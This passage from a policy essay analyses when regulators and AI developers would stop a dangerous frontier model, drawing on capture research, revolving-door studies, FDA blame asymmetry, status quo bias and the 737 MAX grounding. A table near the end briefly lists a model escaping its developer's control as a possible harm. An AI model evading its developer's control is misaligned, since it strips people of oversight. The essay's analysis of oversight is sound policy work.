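Weak regulators don't go easy every time, though. If they did, outsiders would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and weak regulators would start making tough decisions to look able. With the figures above, a weak regulator who cared only about reputation would ignore about 13% of the signals that called for toughness. If able regulators were right 99% of the time and weak ones 51%, that would rise to about 43%. In the model, then, leniency is greatest when weak regulators are close to guessing, which is a real possibility with frontier AI.

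Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate electricity companies in the United States. A company asks for a review of its prices when its costs rise but has no reason to ask when they fall, so customers get a price cut only if the commission opens a review itself. Leaver reasoned that commissioners on short terms worry more about what outsiders think, because they will be looking for other work sooner. Longer terms should therefore bring more reviews when costs are falling if commissioners fear complaints, but fewer if companies buy commissioners' favour, because a corrupt arrangement has more time to develop.

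The data were consistent with regulators fearing complaints. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a 12-point rise in the probability of a review when operating costs were at their lowest, and with no change when they were at their highest. Longer terms were also associated with lower bills. Leaver estimated the saving at about $20 per household a year, but that assumes a household uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly three times the American average, so a saving of about $7 seems more likely.

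The study is evidence against the kind of capture that grows as a regulator and a firm get to know each other. It is less able to rule out the hope of an industry job, because short terms would strengthen that motive too. Leaver credited the phrase "minimal squawk" to George Hilton, who argued in 1972 that commissioners pacify companies because they expect to need work in the industry. Leaver set this explanation aside because laws had largely kept utility commissioners from taking such jobs, but officials who deal with AI often move to AI companies.

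An AI developer is well placed to squawk about a shutdown because it knows more about its model than the regulator does and can publish evidence that the model was safe. It also has good reason to stay quiet when the regulator wrongly lets the model run. But unlike a utility, which knows its own costs, a developer often doesn't know whether its model is dangerous, so it may sincerely protest against a correct stop as loudly as against a wrongful one. Outsiders then learn less about the regulator's ability from a protest, but the regulator faces one after every stop. Mistaken leniency is also harder to hide if the model goes on to cause visible harm.

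In the model, the bias disappears if outsiders learn about mistakes in both directions, because a weak regulator then has no safe choice. An independent tester would help by publishing evidence of danger in AI systems the regulator had left alone. Leaver likewise expected the firm's threat to weaken as more informed groups took an interest.

### What the next employer rewards

The movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates, known as the revolving door, could make officials lenient or strict. Two detailed American studies found opposite effects.

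*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied the examiners who decide whether to grant patents. Many leave for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications. The study linked over a million applications to the examiner who handled each one and to that examiner's later employer. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The Patent Office assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random, so the difference doesn't come from examiners choosing easy cases from firms they favoured.

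An examiner might favour a firm because they like it rather than because they hope to work there, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that could have hired the examiner but didn't. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the eventual employer's ZIP code. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed did not. Examiners were most lenient in years when firms were hiring. The patents they granted to their future employers were also of lower quality by a common measure, receiving 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

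By contrast, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, were tougher than their colleagues if they later joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for defending clients against the SEC, rather than a middling one, were associated with 28% higher damages in their SEC cases, and with a greater chance of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

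Much of the difference probably comes from what the next employer wants. A firm that defends companies against the SEC needs lawyers who know how the SEC builds a strong case, and SEC lawyers show that skill publicly when they win large damages. Tough enforcement also brings such firms more clients, and they don't pay the damages themselves. A patent firm, by contrast, gains directly each time an examiner approves one of its applications, and few people will ever look at the decision.

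The SEC results partly support this. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when the lawyers were based near senior officials in Washington or left for firms with many former SEC staff. In those cases, the new employer may have been paying more for connections than for courtroom skill.

An official who regulates AI may later work for a developer, which bears the loss from a shutdown. That puts the official closer to the patent examiner. A developer might well reward someone who had designed demanding tests, since it needs people who can do that, but it seems much less likely to reward the person who took its best-selling model off the market. Officials who want such jobs might therefore test systems strictly but be reluctant to shut them down. They also have few employers to choose from, since only a handful of companies build frontier models, while a patent examiner who annoys one law firm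 can apply to many others.

Not every official wants such a job, and some who leave will go to auditors or research groups that gain from strict regulation. A shutdown would also be much more public than a patent decision, so an official could not favour a company as quietly.

The SEC study is less reassuring about AI than it first seems, because it covers only cases the SEC filed. The SEC does not release data on companies it investigated and chose not to charge. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by examining well-publicised cases, where the SEC has less freedom not to act, and found no difference in outcomes. That is weak evidence about cases the public never heard of, and a regulator's decision to leave a dangerous model running would usually be one of those. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research inconclusive on whether departing staff had weakened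 SEC enforcement.

### How far the AI industry influences its regulators

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society about industry influence on US AI policy. They held 17 interviews and contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The channels that came up most were:

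| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Control of information about AI systems | 9 |
| The standing of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of these could raise a regulator's threshold, but control of information affects its estimate of the danger. A company that withholds a bad test result lowers that estimate and may leave the regulator's threshold unchanged.

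Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, but most did not believe that industry had already captured US AI policy. Wei and colleagues warned against calling it captured while the debate continued. They held the interviews in January and February 2024, when no rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU. The experts could therefore describe attempts to shape laws, but had no enforcement decisions to judge.

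Influence over laws still matters a great deal for shutdowns. If developers persuade a legislature not to give a regulator the power to stop a model, the regulator cannot stop one, however worried its staff are. One interviewee thought the habit of not enforcing rules could also carry over from earlier technology. The interviewee said that Facebook let advertisers target housing advertisements by race, and that breaches of old rules had sometimes gone on for ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. Some of that inaction may also have been forbearance, where a regulator has grounds to act but chooses not to.

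Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They sorted the ways an industry can capture regulation into 27 mechanisms under five headings: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then labelled 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15.

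Their cases are often more informative than the count. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said he had lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. Birhane and colleagues also described how drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, working with industry, weakened it at each stage until protections for human rights were optional.

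The figure of 249 does not measure how captured regulators are, and Birhane and colleagues did not claim that it does. They took 25 of their 100 articles from a collection that researchers had assembled on capture. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits, and 11 of those contained no mechanism. The two people labelling each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their disagreements. The count includes companies breaking copyright or privacy law, which is little evidence of whether a regulator would shut down a model. It also includes governments adopting the industry's framing of an issue. That would not be enough to show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because ministers can believe that regulation slows innovation without being lobbied.

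The two studies together give good evidence that AI companies try hard to influence policy and sometimes get what they want. Neither measures how much danger a regulator would tolerate before stopping a system.

### People who have changed sides

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who now work in the AI industry. The project campaigns against corporate influence on government, and its definition of the industry includes chip makers, investment firms that prominently back AI startups, and consultancies with AI clients, as well as developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

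The tally counts only job moves. It doesn't show how many of these people had any authority over AI, or whether any of them was lenient toward a future employer. It also doesn't show how many of their colleagues went into other industries, so we can't tell whether AI companies hired an unusual share. The project acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay. Officials who didn't expect to leave had little reason to seek a future employer's favor.

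The list deliberately covers one party, but AI companies have hired from both. OpenAI recruited Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team before its planned share sale, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. By October, Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, one to its board, and OpenAI had hired at least three, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, 东方财富网, in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). Current officials of either party can see that such jobs exist. In the patent study, this prospect of a job seemed to produce the leniency more than any agreement with a particular firm did.

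People have moved in both directions between AI developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, stepped down soon after Trump took office in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Goldman wrote that the administration dismissed Burns after days in the job, while Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) wrote that the department changed its mind while it was still taking him on.

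Kelly's move followed a change of government, so it is weak evidence about leniency. The Burns episode is also weak evidence, because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time and some officials complained that nobody had told them of the appointment. deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers who came to the SEC from private firms and found no systematic difference in how tough they were. The sample was small, but the finding gives a government some reason not to reject an expert just for having worked in the industry. Such experts are also hard to replace. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, who compared AI with the young nuclear energy industry of the 1950s, said that AI policy has few credible leaders without ties to the industry.

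The rapid turnover of directors may matter more than where each one came from. Leaver's results suggest that officials with short, insecure terms worry more about complaints. A director who can lose the job within days has good reason to avoid arguing with a powerful company or a minister who favours it.

CAISI also depends on the companies it tests. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, under agreements with developers. If a harsh finding led a developer to stop cooperating, CAISI would lose access to that company's next model. Its staff could reasonably keep quiet about a moderate danger now so that they could detect a worse one later, and a developer could take advantage of that. CAISI's small budget makes the dependence worse. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, about what Anthropic took in every 80 minutes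 in the third quarter. Legal powers to demand access would remove much of this pressure.

### The state as customer and competitor

Governments use frontier models, so shutting one down can deprive them of a tool they rely on. Mitchell cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to the model because it can break into computer systems, an ability that is dangerous in public hands but valuable to an intelligence agency.

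Whether being a customer makes a government reluctant to order a shutdown depends on what the shutdown would end. A government can order a company to withdraw a model from the public and keep using the model itself, which gives it little reason as a customer to hesitate. It might even gain, since its adversaries would lose access. It would probably be more reluctant if the shutdown would also end its own use, or halt the training of a successor it wants.

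Other parts of the same government may fear the model more than they depend on it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. A finance ministry has a large c because it would have to deal with a banking crisis. The threshold could therefore depend a good deal on which department has the power to stop a system.

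Governments also compete with each other. Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported that companies regularly told policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "AI arms race" with China. Birhane and colleagues found the national interest among the most common arguments for regulating the industry lightly. Companies have an obvious motive for making this argument, but it may still be true. If stopping an American model would let a hostile state get ahead, the American public would lose something, and a regulator ought to count that loss. Officials are biased when they accept the claim without asking how far stopping one system would set the country back.

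National rivalry also raises the problem of whose losses count. Suppose a dangerous model would do harm of 990 across the world, a quarter of it in the country that regulates the model, while that country would bear the whole loss of 10 from a wrongful stop. A regulator that served its own citizens perfectly would stop the model once the probability that it was dangerous reached 10 / (10 + 247.5), or about 3.9%. The threshold that would serve everyone is 1%. This gap would exist even if the regulator were neither captured nor cowardly, so changing its staff would not close it. A developer with customers and possible lawsuits in many countries might take a wider view in this one respect.

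Some officials must both promote the industry and restrain it. When the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its title, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping systems secure. A year later, according to Axios, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and then led talks at an international summit about expanding access to advanced AI. An official with both duties will look successful when American models sell abroad, and less successful if a system is shut down. Lutnick's export controls show that such an official can still restrain the industry.

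A regulator also has motives to intervene. Leaver contrasted Stigler's account with that of William Niskanen, who thought officials mainly pursue larger budgets. An agency that wants more money and staff may benefit from a dramatic intervention, particularly if the agency is new and has to show that it is needed.

### When a captured regulator stops too much

Companies can also use regulation against their competitors. In Stigler's original account, established firms often want more regulation, because licences and costly requirements keep newcomers out. A regulator captured in this way would be too quick to stop some systems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises this concern about AI, arguing that lawmakers who rush to protect the public know little about the technology, so they turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have their own interests.

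The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were less worried. Only three of the 17 interviews mentioned using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, since few newcomers could afford one anyway. The other said that AI companies had not yet turned their products into a successful business, so they had no position to defend. That was a fair point in early 2024, but it no longer holds for a company that takes in $16.8 billion in a quarter.

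Still, training costs so much that barriers against newcomers would probably have a limited effect on frontier models. Few newcomers reach the frontier, and established companies own most of the systems that a regulator might have to stop. Barriers could hurt smaller developers badly, especially those that publish their models' weights, while leaving the regulator as reluctant as ever to act against the largest firms.

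Rivalry among the large companies is the more serious possibility. Axios reported that before the June order against Anthropic, Amazon, which develops its own models, took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. A competitor may gain from reporting a danger, but it may also be one of the few outsiders able to recognise a real one, so its motive doesn't reliably show whether the warning is true. The regulator can check the evidence for itself and test the competitor's model for the same fault.

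If companies do capture a regulator in this way, its threshold for stopping a system will vary by firm, as a hostile regulator's does, and will be higher for firms with influence than for those without it. A legislator who wants to know whether a regulator will stop a dangerous system should therefore ask how it would treat the developer with the most influence in government, since it would be most reluctant to act against that one.

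## Work out which mistakes each body is blamed for

The best-known criticism of regulators' incentives is that they make officials too quick to say no. Critics usually point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, their families appear on television, but if it holds back a drug that would have saved people, their families usually never learn that the drug existed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* argues that officials therefore fear approving a bad drug far more than refusing a good one.

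Henry Miller, a former FDA official, led the review of a new kind of insulin in the early 1980s. He recalls that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Congress encouraged this attitude. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, although hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

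Blame asymmetry is the difference between the blame a decider takes for a wrongful stop and the blame it takes for a wrongful continuation. If refusing a drug counts as a stop, then on this account drug officials take very little blame for wrongful stops and a great deal for wrongful continuations, so they refuse at a slight sign of danger. If AI regulators were in the same position, they would stop systems much sooner than developers would, and legislators would have to worry mainly about wrongful stops.

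### Is drug approval too strict?

In 1973, Peltzman, who later extended Stigler's account of capture, tried to measure the harm done by a 1962 law that required companies to prove new drugs were effective as well as safe. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) recounts his findings. Peltzman estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. Congress intended some of this fall, because it wanted to keep ineffective drugs off the market. But drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. Peltzman concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

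This is evidence that the law was expensive, but only weak evidence that officials feared blame, because Congress had set the standard and the FDA would have had to enforce it either way. Estimates of deaths from delay are less reliable. One critic calculated that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, found the claim plausible but said it wasn't based on a rigorous statistical method, and they knew of no study that had confirmed it.

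The standard approval test allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what level would do patients the least harm overall, counting both useless drugs approved and good drugs refused. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has no good treatment, the best level was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the standard was too lax.

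Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier version of the paper, explained the difference. They rated the severity of each disease from 0 to 1 and gave the side effects of a useless drug a severity of 0.07. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, so refusing a good drug did ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. Prostate cancer scored only 0.05, which is less than the side effects. The standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases they examined and too lax for five. But those five, which include diabetes and breast cancer, accounted for about 74 million cases, against 23 million for the other 20, so the FDA looks mostly too lax if we count patients rather than diseases.

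The figures are rough, because the calculation assumes that half of all tested drugs work and that every useless drug has equally bad side effects. Still, if officials feared only approving bad drugs, we would expect them to have been too strict for every disease. Their errors in both directions look more like the result of applying one conventional number to every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo noted that this convention came partly from quality testing in factories.

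Blame also shifts when people harmed by a refusal speak up. Even the FDA's critics concede that AIDS patients forced it to answer for withholding drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and in return set deadlines for the agency, such as finishing 90% of priority reviews within six months. In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), the Institute of Medicine warned that setting targets for speed but none for monitoring safety after approval could lead staff to put speed first. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) described critics attacking the FDA from both sides.

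Schmidt's remark no longer describes Congress. In February 2026, a Senate committee held a hearing titled *From Regulator to Roadblock* (Senate Aging Committee, 2026). One witness, the doctor Jeremy Schmahmann, objected to the FDA's rejection of troriluzole, a rare-disease drug. He said the trial the FDA wanted would take five to eight years and patients would die during it, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In July, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a statement criticising the FDA for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease.

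### Once people are using it

Withdrawing a product is different from refusing to approve one. Before approval, the FDA can demand more data or changes because the company needs its permission to sell. After approval, according to the National Academies, the FDA's main options if it learns of a danger are to withdraw approval or try to persuade the manufacturer to act.

The people who lose from a wrongful stop also become easy to identify. Patients who would have benefited from a refused drug seldom know who they are, but people who use a product notice when it disappears and may campaign to get it back, as ChatGPT users did over GPT-4o. The people who would be harmed if the product stayed on sale may not know who they are.

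A regulator that withdraws a product it approved also has to admit that it may have been wrong. The Institute of Medicine reported that critics objected to giving the staff who had approved a drug sole authority over its safety after approval. A separate office monitored drugs already on sale, but its staff mostly gave advice and had almost no power. The problem is similar to that of bank managers who are slow to recognise their own bad loans. But the two offices also had an honest scientific disagreement. The approval staff had trained on randomised trials and often distrusted the case reports and population studies that the safety staff used. It would be hard to tell that distrust apart from reluctance to admit a mistake.

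An AI regulator has less to admit if it never approved the system. The American and European powers described earlier let officials act against models already on the market without requiring them to approve each one first. CAISI might be embarrassed if it had tested a model and raised no objection, but a formal approval would be harder to disown. A legislature that introduced licences for frontier models might therefore get a regulator that is stricter before release and slower to act afterwards.

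Some extra reluctance to withdraw a product is justified because the public also loses more, since users may turn to something worse. Mulligan argued that studies of FDA delay should count the unproven remedies people take while they wait, and people who lose a model might similarly switch to one with weaker safeguards. If disruption adds 10 to the public's loss from any stop, right or wrong, the public's threshold rises from 1% to 2%. The same addition raised the threshold of the regulator that was sure to be blamed for harm from 1% to 11%, because that regulator had so little at stake before.

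### Leaving things as they are

Officials may also favour a running system simply because it is running. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one decision, students had inherited money and had to choose how to invest it. Some saw the options with none presented as the current investment. Others read that much of the money was already in one of them and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Each student saw only one version of a question.

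Students chose an option more often when it was already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated the size of the effect with a hypothetical election. Two candidates who would otherwise split the vote evenly would finish at 59% to 41% if one were the incumbent. With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% instead of 25%. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference. The same pattern appeared in real decisions, such as Harvard employees' choice of health plans.

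Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans recruited online. They found the bias in the questions about dividing a budget, choosing investments and choosing a job at a college, but no substantial support for it in the question about the colour of a car.

In these questions, keeping things as they were also meant doing nothing, so people might have been attached to the status quo or might have been avoiding action. The second explanation is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by inaction less harshly than harm by action. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron separated the two explanations with scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted. People still preferred inaction, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from acting. In a task that required no action, the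 status-quo bias disappeared, and Ritov and Baron concluded that omission bias caused at least part of it.

*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov) varied the starting position and the action separately. People always judged causing the worse outcome by acting more harshly than causing it by failing to act. For the better outcome, this difference shrank or reversed.

These experiments help explain how the same officials could be too strict about new drugs and too lenient about old ones. Before approval, doing nothing keeps a drug off the market, so both biases favour refusal. After approval, doing nothing keeps it on sale, so both favour leaving it there. Both also favour keeping an AI system running once it is in use. If permission to run a system expired unless the regulator renewed it, the two biases would conflict, because doing nothing would shut the system down.

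Outsiders may blame a regulator more for damage from a shutdown it ordered than for equal damage from a system it left running. A developer can't as easily claim it did nothing, because it built the system and sells access to it.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. The participants made hypothetical choices and had no careers at risk. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected real decisions to show more bias, because people become invested in their earlier choices and organisations add pressure. But a shift from 50% to 59% is modest, and strong evidence of danger should overcome it. The effect should be largest in borderline cases.

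### Which harms bring blame

A regulator takes the blame for harm only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to the system, and does so while the officials responsible still have careers to lose. Let q be the chance of all this happening, given that the system is dangerous and keeps running. For the regulator that would lose 99 if it took full blame, c becomes 99q. It refuses a new system when

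p > 1 / (1 + 99q).

Once the system is in use and every stop brings protests that cost the regulator 10, it orders a shutdown when

p > 11 / (1 + 99q).

| Chance that the regulator takes the blame for harm (q) | Refuses a new system when danger is likelier than | Shuts down a system in use when danger is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 11% |
| 50% | 2% | 22% |
| 20% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 9% | Never |

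The public's threshold doesn't depend on q, because harm hurts people whether or not anyone traces it to the system. But a regulator that cares about blame is likely to act quickly when harm is sudden, countable and easy to trace, and slowly when it is gradual, shows up only in statistics or has yet to happen.

Some drugs do harm that shows up only in statistics. In one trial, the painkiller Vioxx doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist estimated the deaths at 27,000 to 55,000 in a memorandum that Carpenter and Ting described as controversial. But heart attacks are common, so a doctor could rarely say whether the drug had caused a particular one. The claim that a bad drug has visible victims is much truer of unusual injuries than of a rise in a common disease.

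Two decongestants offer a rough check on the prediction. DePeau-Wilson's *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* reports that the FDA moved swiftly against one after researchers linked it to strokes in 2000. In 2007, two pharmacists challenged the evidence that the other, oral phenylephrine, was effective, but the FDA did not announce plans to remove it until November 2024. About half of American households had bought a product containing it in the year before. The contrast fits the prediction, but an ineffective drug does less harm than one that causes strokes, so an unbiased regulator would also have taken longer to remove it.

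When an injury is traced to a product, the regulator is more likely to be blamed, but the product is also more likely to be dangerous, and an unbiased regulator should respond to that. Treating two dangers differently shows bias only if they are equally probable and equally serious, and stopping them would do equal damage.

The table below applies the prediction to AI. Its rankings are judgments about how easily people could assign blame for each harm, because nobody has measured q for any of them.

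| Harm | How easily blame would reach the regulator | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses a model to rob a bank, and the developer's logs show it | Very easily: there is one event, a known loss and a record | Fast |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Easily after an attack, if investigators can show that the model helped | Fast after an attack, slow before one |
| Long conversations with a model worsen some users' mental illness | With difficulty: families may have the conversations, but the illness has other causes | Slow until several cases have names and faces |
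| A model gives slightly worse medical advice than its rivals to millions of people | Hardly at all: only a statistical study could reveal the harm | Very slow |
| A model may one day escape its developer's control but has harmed nobody | Hardly at all today: there is no victim, and the officials may have left before there is one | Slowest |

This ranking doesn't depend on how severe the harm is. Loss of control could do the most damage, but the case for a shutdown would rest on test results and arguments, while customers who would lose the model could call their representatives the same day.

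A warning on the record can change this. If a tester shows officials exactly how a model could help an attacker, and an attack follows, the officials can't claim that nobody told them. The warning therefore raises q before any harm has happened. This may help explain the June 2026 order, which a simple version of the prediction doesn't easily explain. Anthropic protested that no jailbreak disclosed to the company had led to harm, but the government acted anyway.

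### Whom customers, investors and courts blame

Customers and investors blame a developer for wrongly stopping a system. Customers know at once that they have lost the service and who took it away. They may be just as angry about a correct stop, unless the developer can show them the danger. Courts and the public blame a developer for harm, but a court generally needs a victim, a loss and evidence that the product caused it. Courts can therefore punish a developer much more easily for a cyberattack traced to its product than for slightly worse advice spread over millions of conversations, and they can do very little about a disaster that hasn't happened.

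So we should expect developers to be slow to act on many of the same dangers as regulators. The developer in the earlier illustration stopped the system at 9%. If it had only a 20% chance of being held responsible, its threshold would rise to 45%, compared with 53% for the regulator in the same position. Transferring authority from one to the other would do little about dangers that neither expects to be held responsible for.

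Fear of lawsuits can also make a company more cautious than its customers would like. Montazerhodjat and Lo pointed out that people dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about a drug's side effects than a drug company does, since its shareholders would pay for the lawsuits. An AI developer might withdraw a companion chatbot after a few deaths were traced to it, even if most users wanted to keep it.

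The two bodies' values of q could differ most for harm that takes years to appear. An official may leave office long before then, while the company will still be there for people to sue. The developer may therefore have more to fear from slow harms, up to what the company is worth.

What the developer knew also matters. The Institute of Medicine described lawsuits over whether drug companies had been open about what they knew and when they knew it. An AI developer's logs and test results could become evidence in similar lawsuits. Once an engineer has warned the company in writing, keeping the system running is legally riskier. That gives the company a reason to stop, but also a reason to discourage engineers from putting warnings in writing.

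Customers' anger also depends on who orders the stop. If a regulator does, the developer can tell its customers that it had no choice, and the regulator takes more of the blame. Each body may therefore prefer that the other order the stop. If both can stop a system, both may wait, and each can later say that the other could have acted.

### When nobody is left to blame

If an AI system killed everyone, as some people fear one could, no court or legislature would survive to blame anyone, so fear of blame gives officials and executives no reason to prevent it. This is a serious objection to relying on blame, and a weaker form of it applies to disasters that most people would survive.

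Blame becomes a poorer guide as disasters get larger, because an official can lose a career only once. Suppose a dangerous system would do a hundred times as much harm as in the earlier illustration, 99,000 instead of 990. The public's threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.01%, but the regulator's would stay at 11% because the regulator already expected to lose everything it could. This problem arises long before disasters are large enough to leave no survivors.

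If an official counts dying along with everyone else as a loss of 100,000, on a scale where protests are a loss of 10, the official would shut the system down once the chance of that outcome passed about 0.01%, even with no fear of blame. If rivals' systems posed most of the danger, and stopping this one removed only a hundredth of it, the threshold would still be only about 1.1%. Self-preservation could therefore make officials and executives much more cautious than the fear of hearings or lawsuits does. But it affects only those who believe the danger is real, and people who would suffer for stopping a system have a motive not to believe it.

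People can also blame a decider before anything goes wrong. AIDS patients did not wait for a court to establish how many deaths delay had caused. Voters who fear an AI system could likewise blame an official who leaves it running, and this would hurt the official even if the fear was unjustified. Developers can suffer the same loss, r, when employees resign or customers leave. With q at 10%, the regulator in the table never shuts down a system in use. An r of 5 would lower its threshold to 55%, and an r of 10 would lower it to 9%.

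## Check who stopped first with aircraft, drugs, banks and reactors

Governments and companies have stopped few AI systems, but for decades they have grounded aircraft, withdrawn drugs, closed banks and shut down reactors. After a disaster, investigators often obtain internal documents, so we sometimes know what the company and the regulator each believed when they chose to wait. The comparison with AI is loose, because engineers can usually find the faulty part of an aircraft, and finding the fault in a frontier model is much harder. But the incentives are similar. The maker loses sales if its product is stopped, and the regulator has to deal with objections from the maker and its customers.

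### The 737 MAX after one crash

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Airlines had been flying the model for 17 months. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so a control program called MCAS kept pushing it down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Eight days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aircraft regulator, sent pilots emergency instructions. It also decided that Boeing had to redesign MCAS. That left the question of whether to ground the aircraft until the new version was ready.

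In December, FAA staff estimated that without a redesign, the 737 MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, during the 30-year life of the fleet. The estimate appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months after the crash.

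The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so it was accepting the risk of a crash in the seven months before then, not 15 crashes. That risk was about 2%. The estimate of 15 crashes covered 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, which is one crash for every 9,600 years that a single aircraft spends in service. The roughly 350 aircraft in service would add up to about 200 such years in seven months. The risk might have been 4%, because the fleet would take years to reach its full size, and the same 15 crashes would then come from fewer years of flying. The committee took the estimate to mean one crash every two years, which would make the risk about 25%, but that rate applied to all 4,800 aircraft when only a few hundred were flying.

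With a 2% chance of a crash and about 190 deaths per crash, the expected loss from waiting was about four lives. Air passengers expect much better odds than that, but a regulator who believed the 2% figure could have argued honestly for waiting.

But the figure was probably far too low. It depended on 99 pilots in 100 responding correctly if MCAS misfired. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, when FAA guidance allows four, and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test with the FAA. If one pilot in ten had failed instead of one in a hundred, the chance of a crash before July would have been between 20% and a third.

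Part of the FAA's failure was ignorance, for which Boeing was partly responsible, but the FAA did little to find out more. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the agency's estimate. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". Bahrami had spent four years at a trade association that represents Boeing before returning to the FAA in 2017. Careers like his make people worry about the revolving door, but his doesn't show why he didn't know the figure, because senior officials at a large agency miss a great deal.

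Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA later in 2019, defended the agency to Congress by saying it had believed the emergency instructions were enough, Aerospace America reported. Boeing was even less worried. In January 2019, it proposed that pilots needed only to read some written material about the redesigned program, arguing that the differences MCAS made did not affect flight safety. On March 1, the FAA agreed to test the proposal but warned Boeing that it might fail.

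### The three days after the second crash

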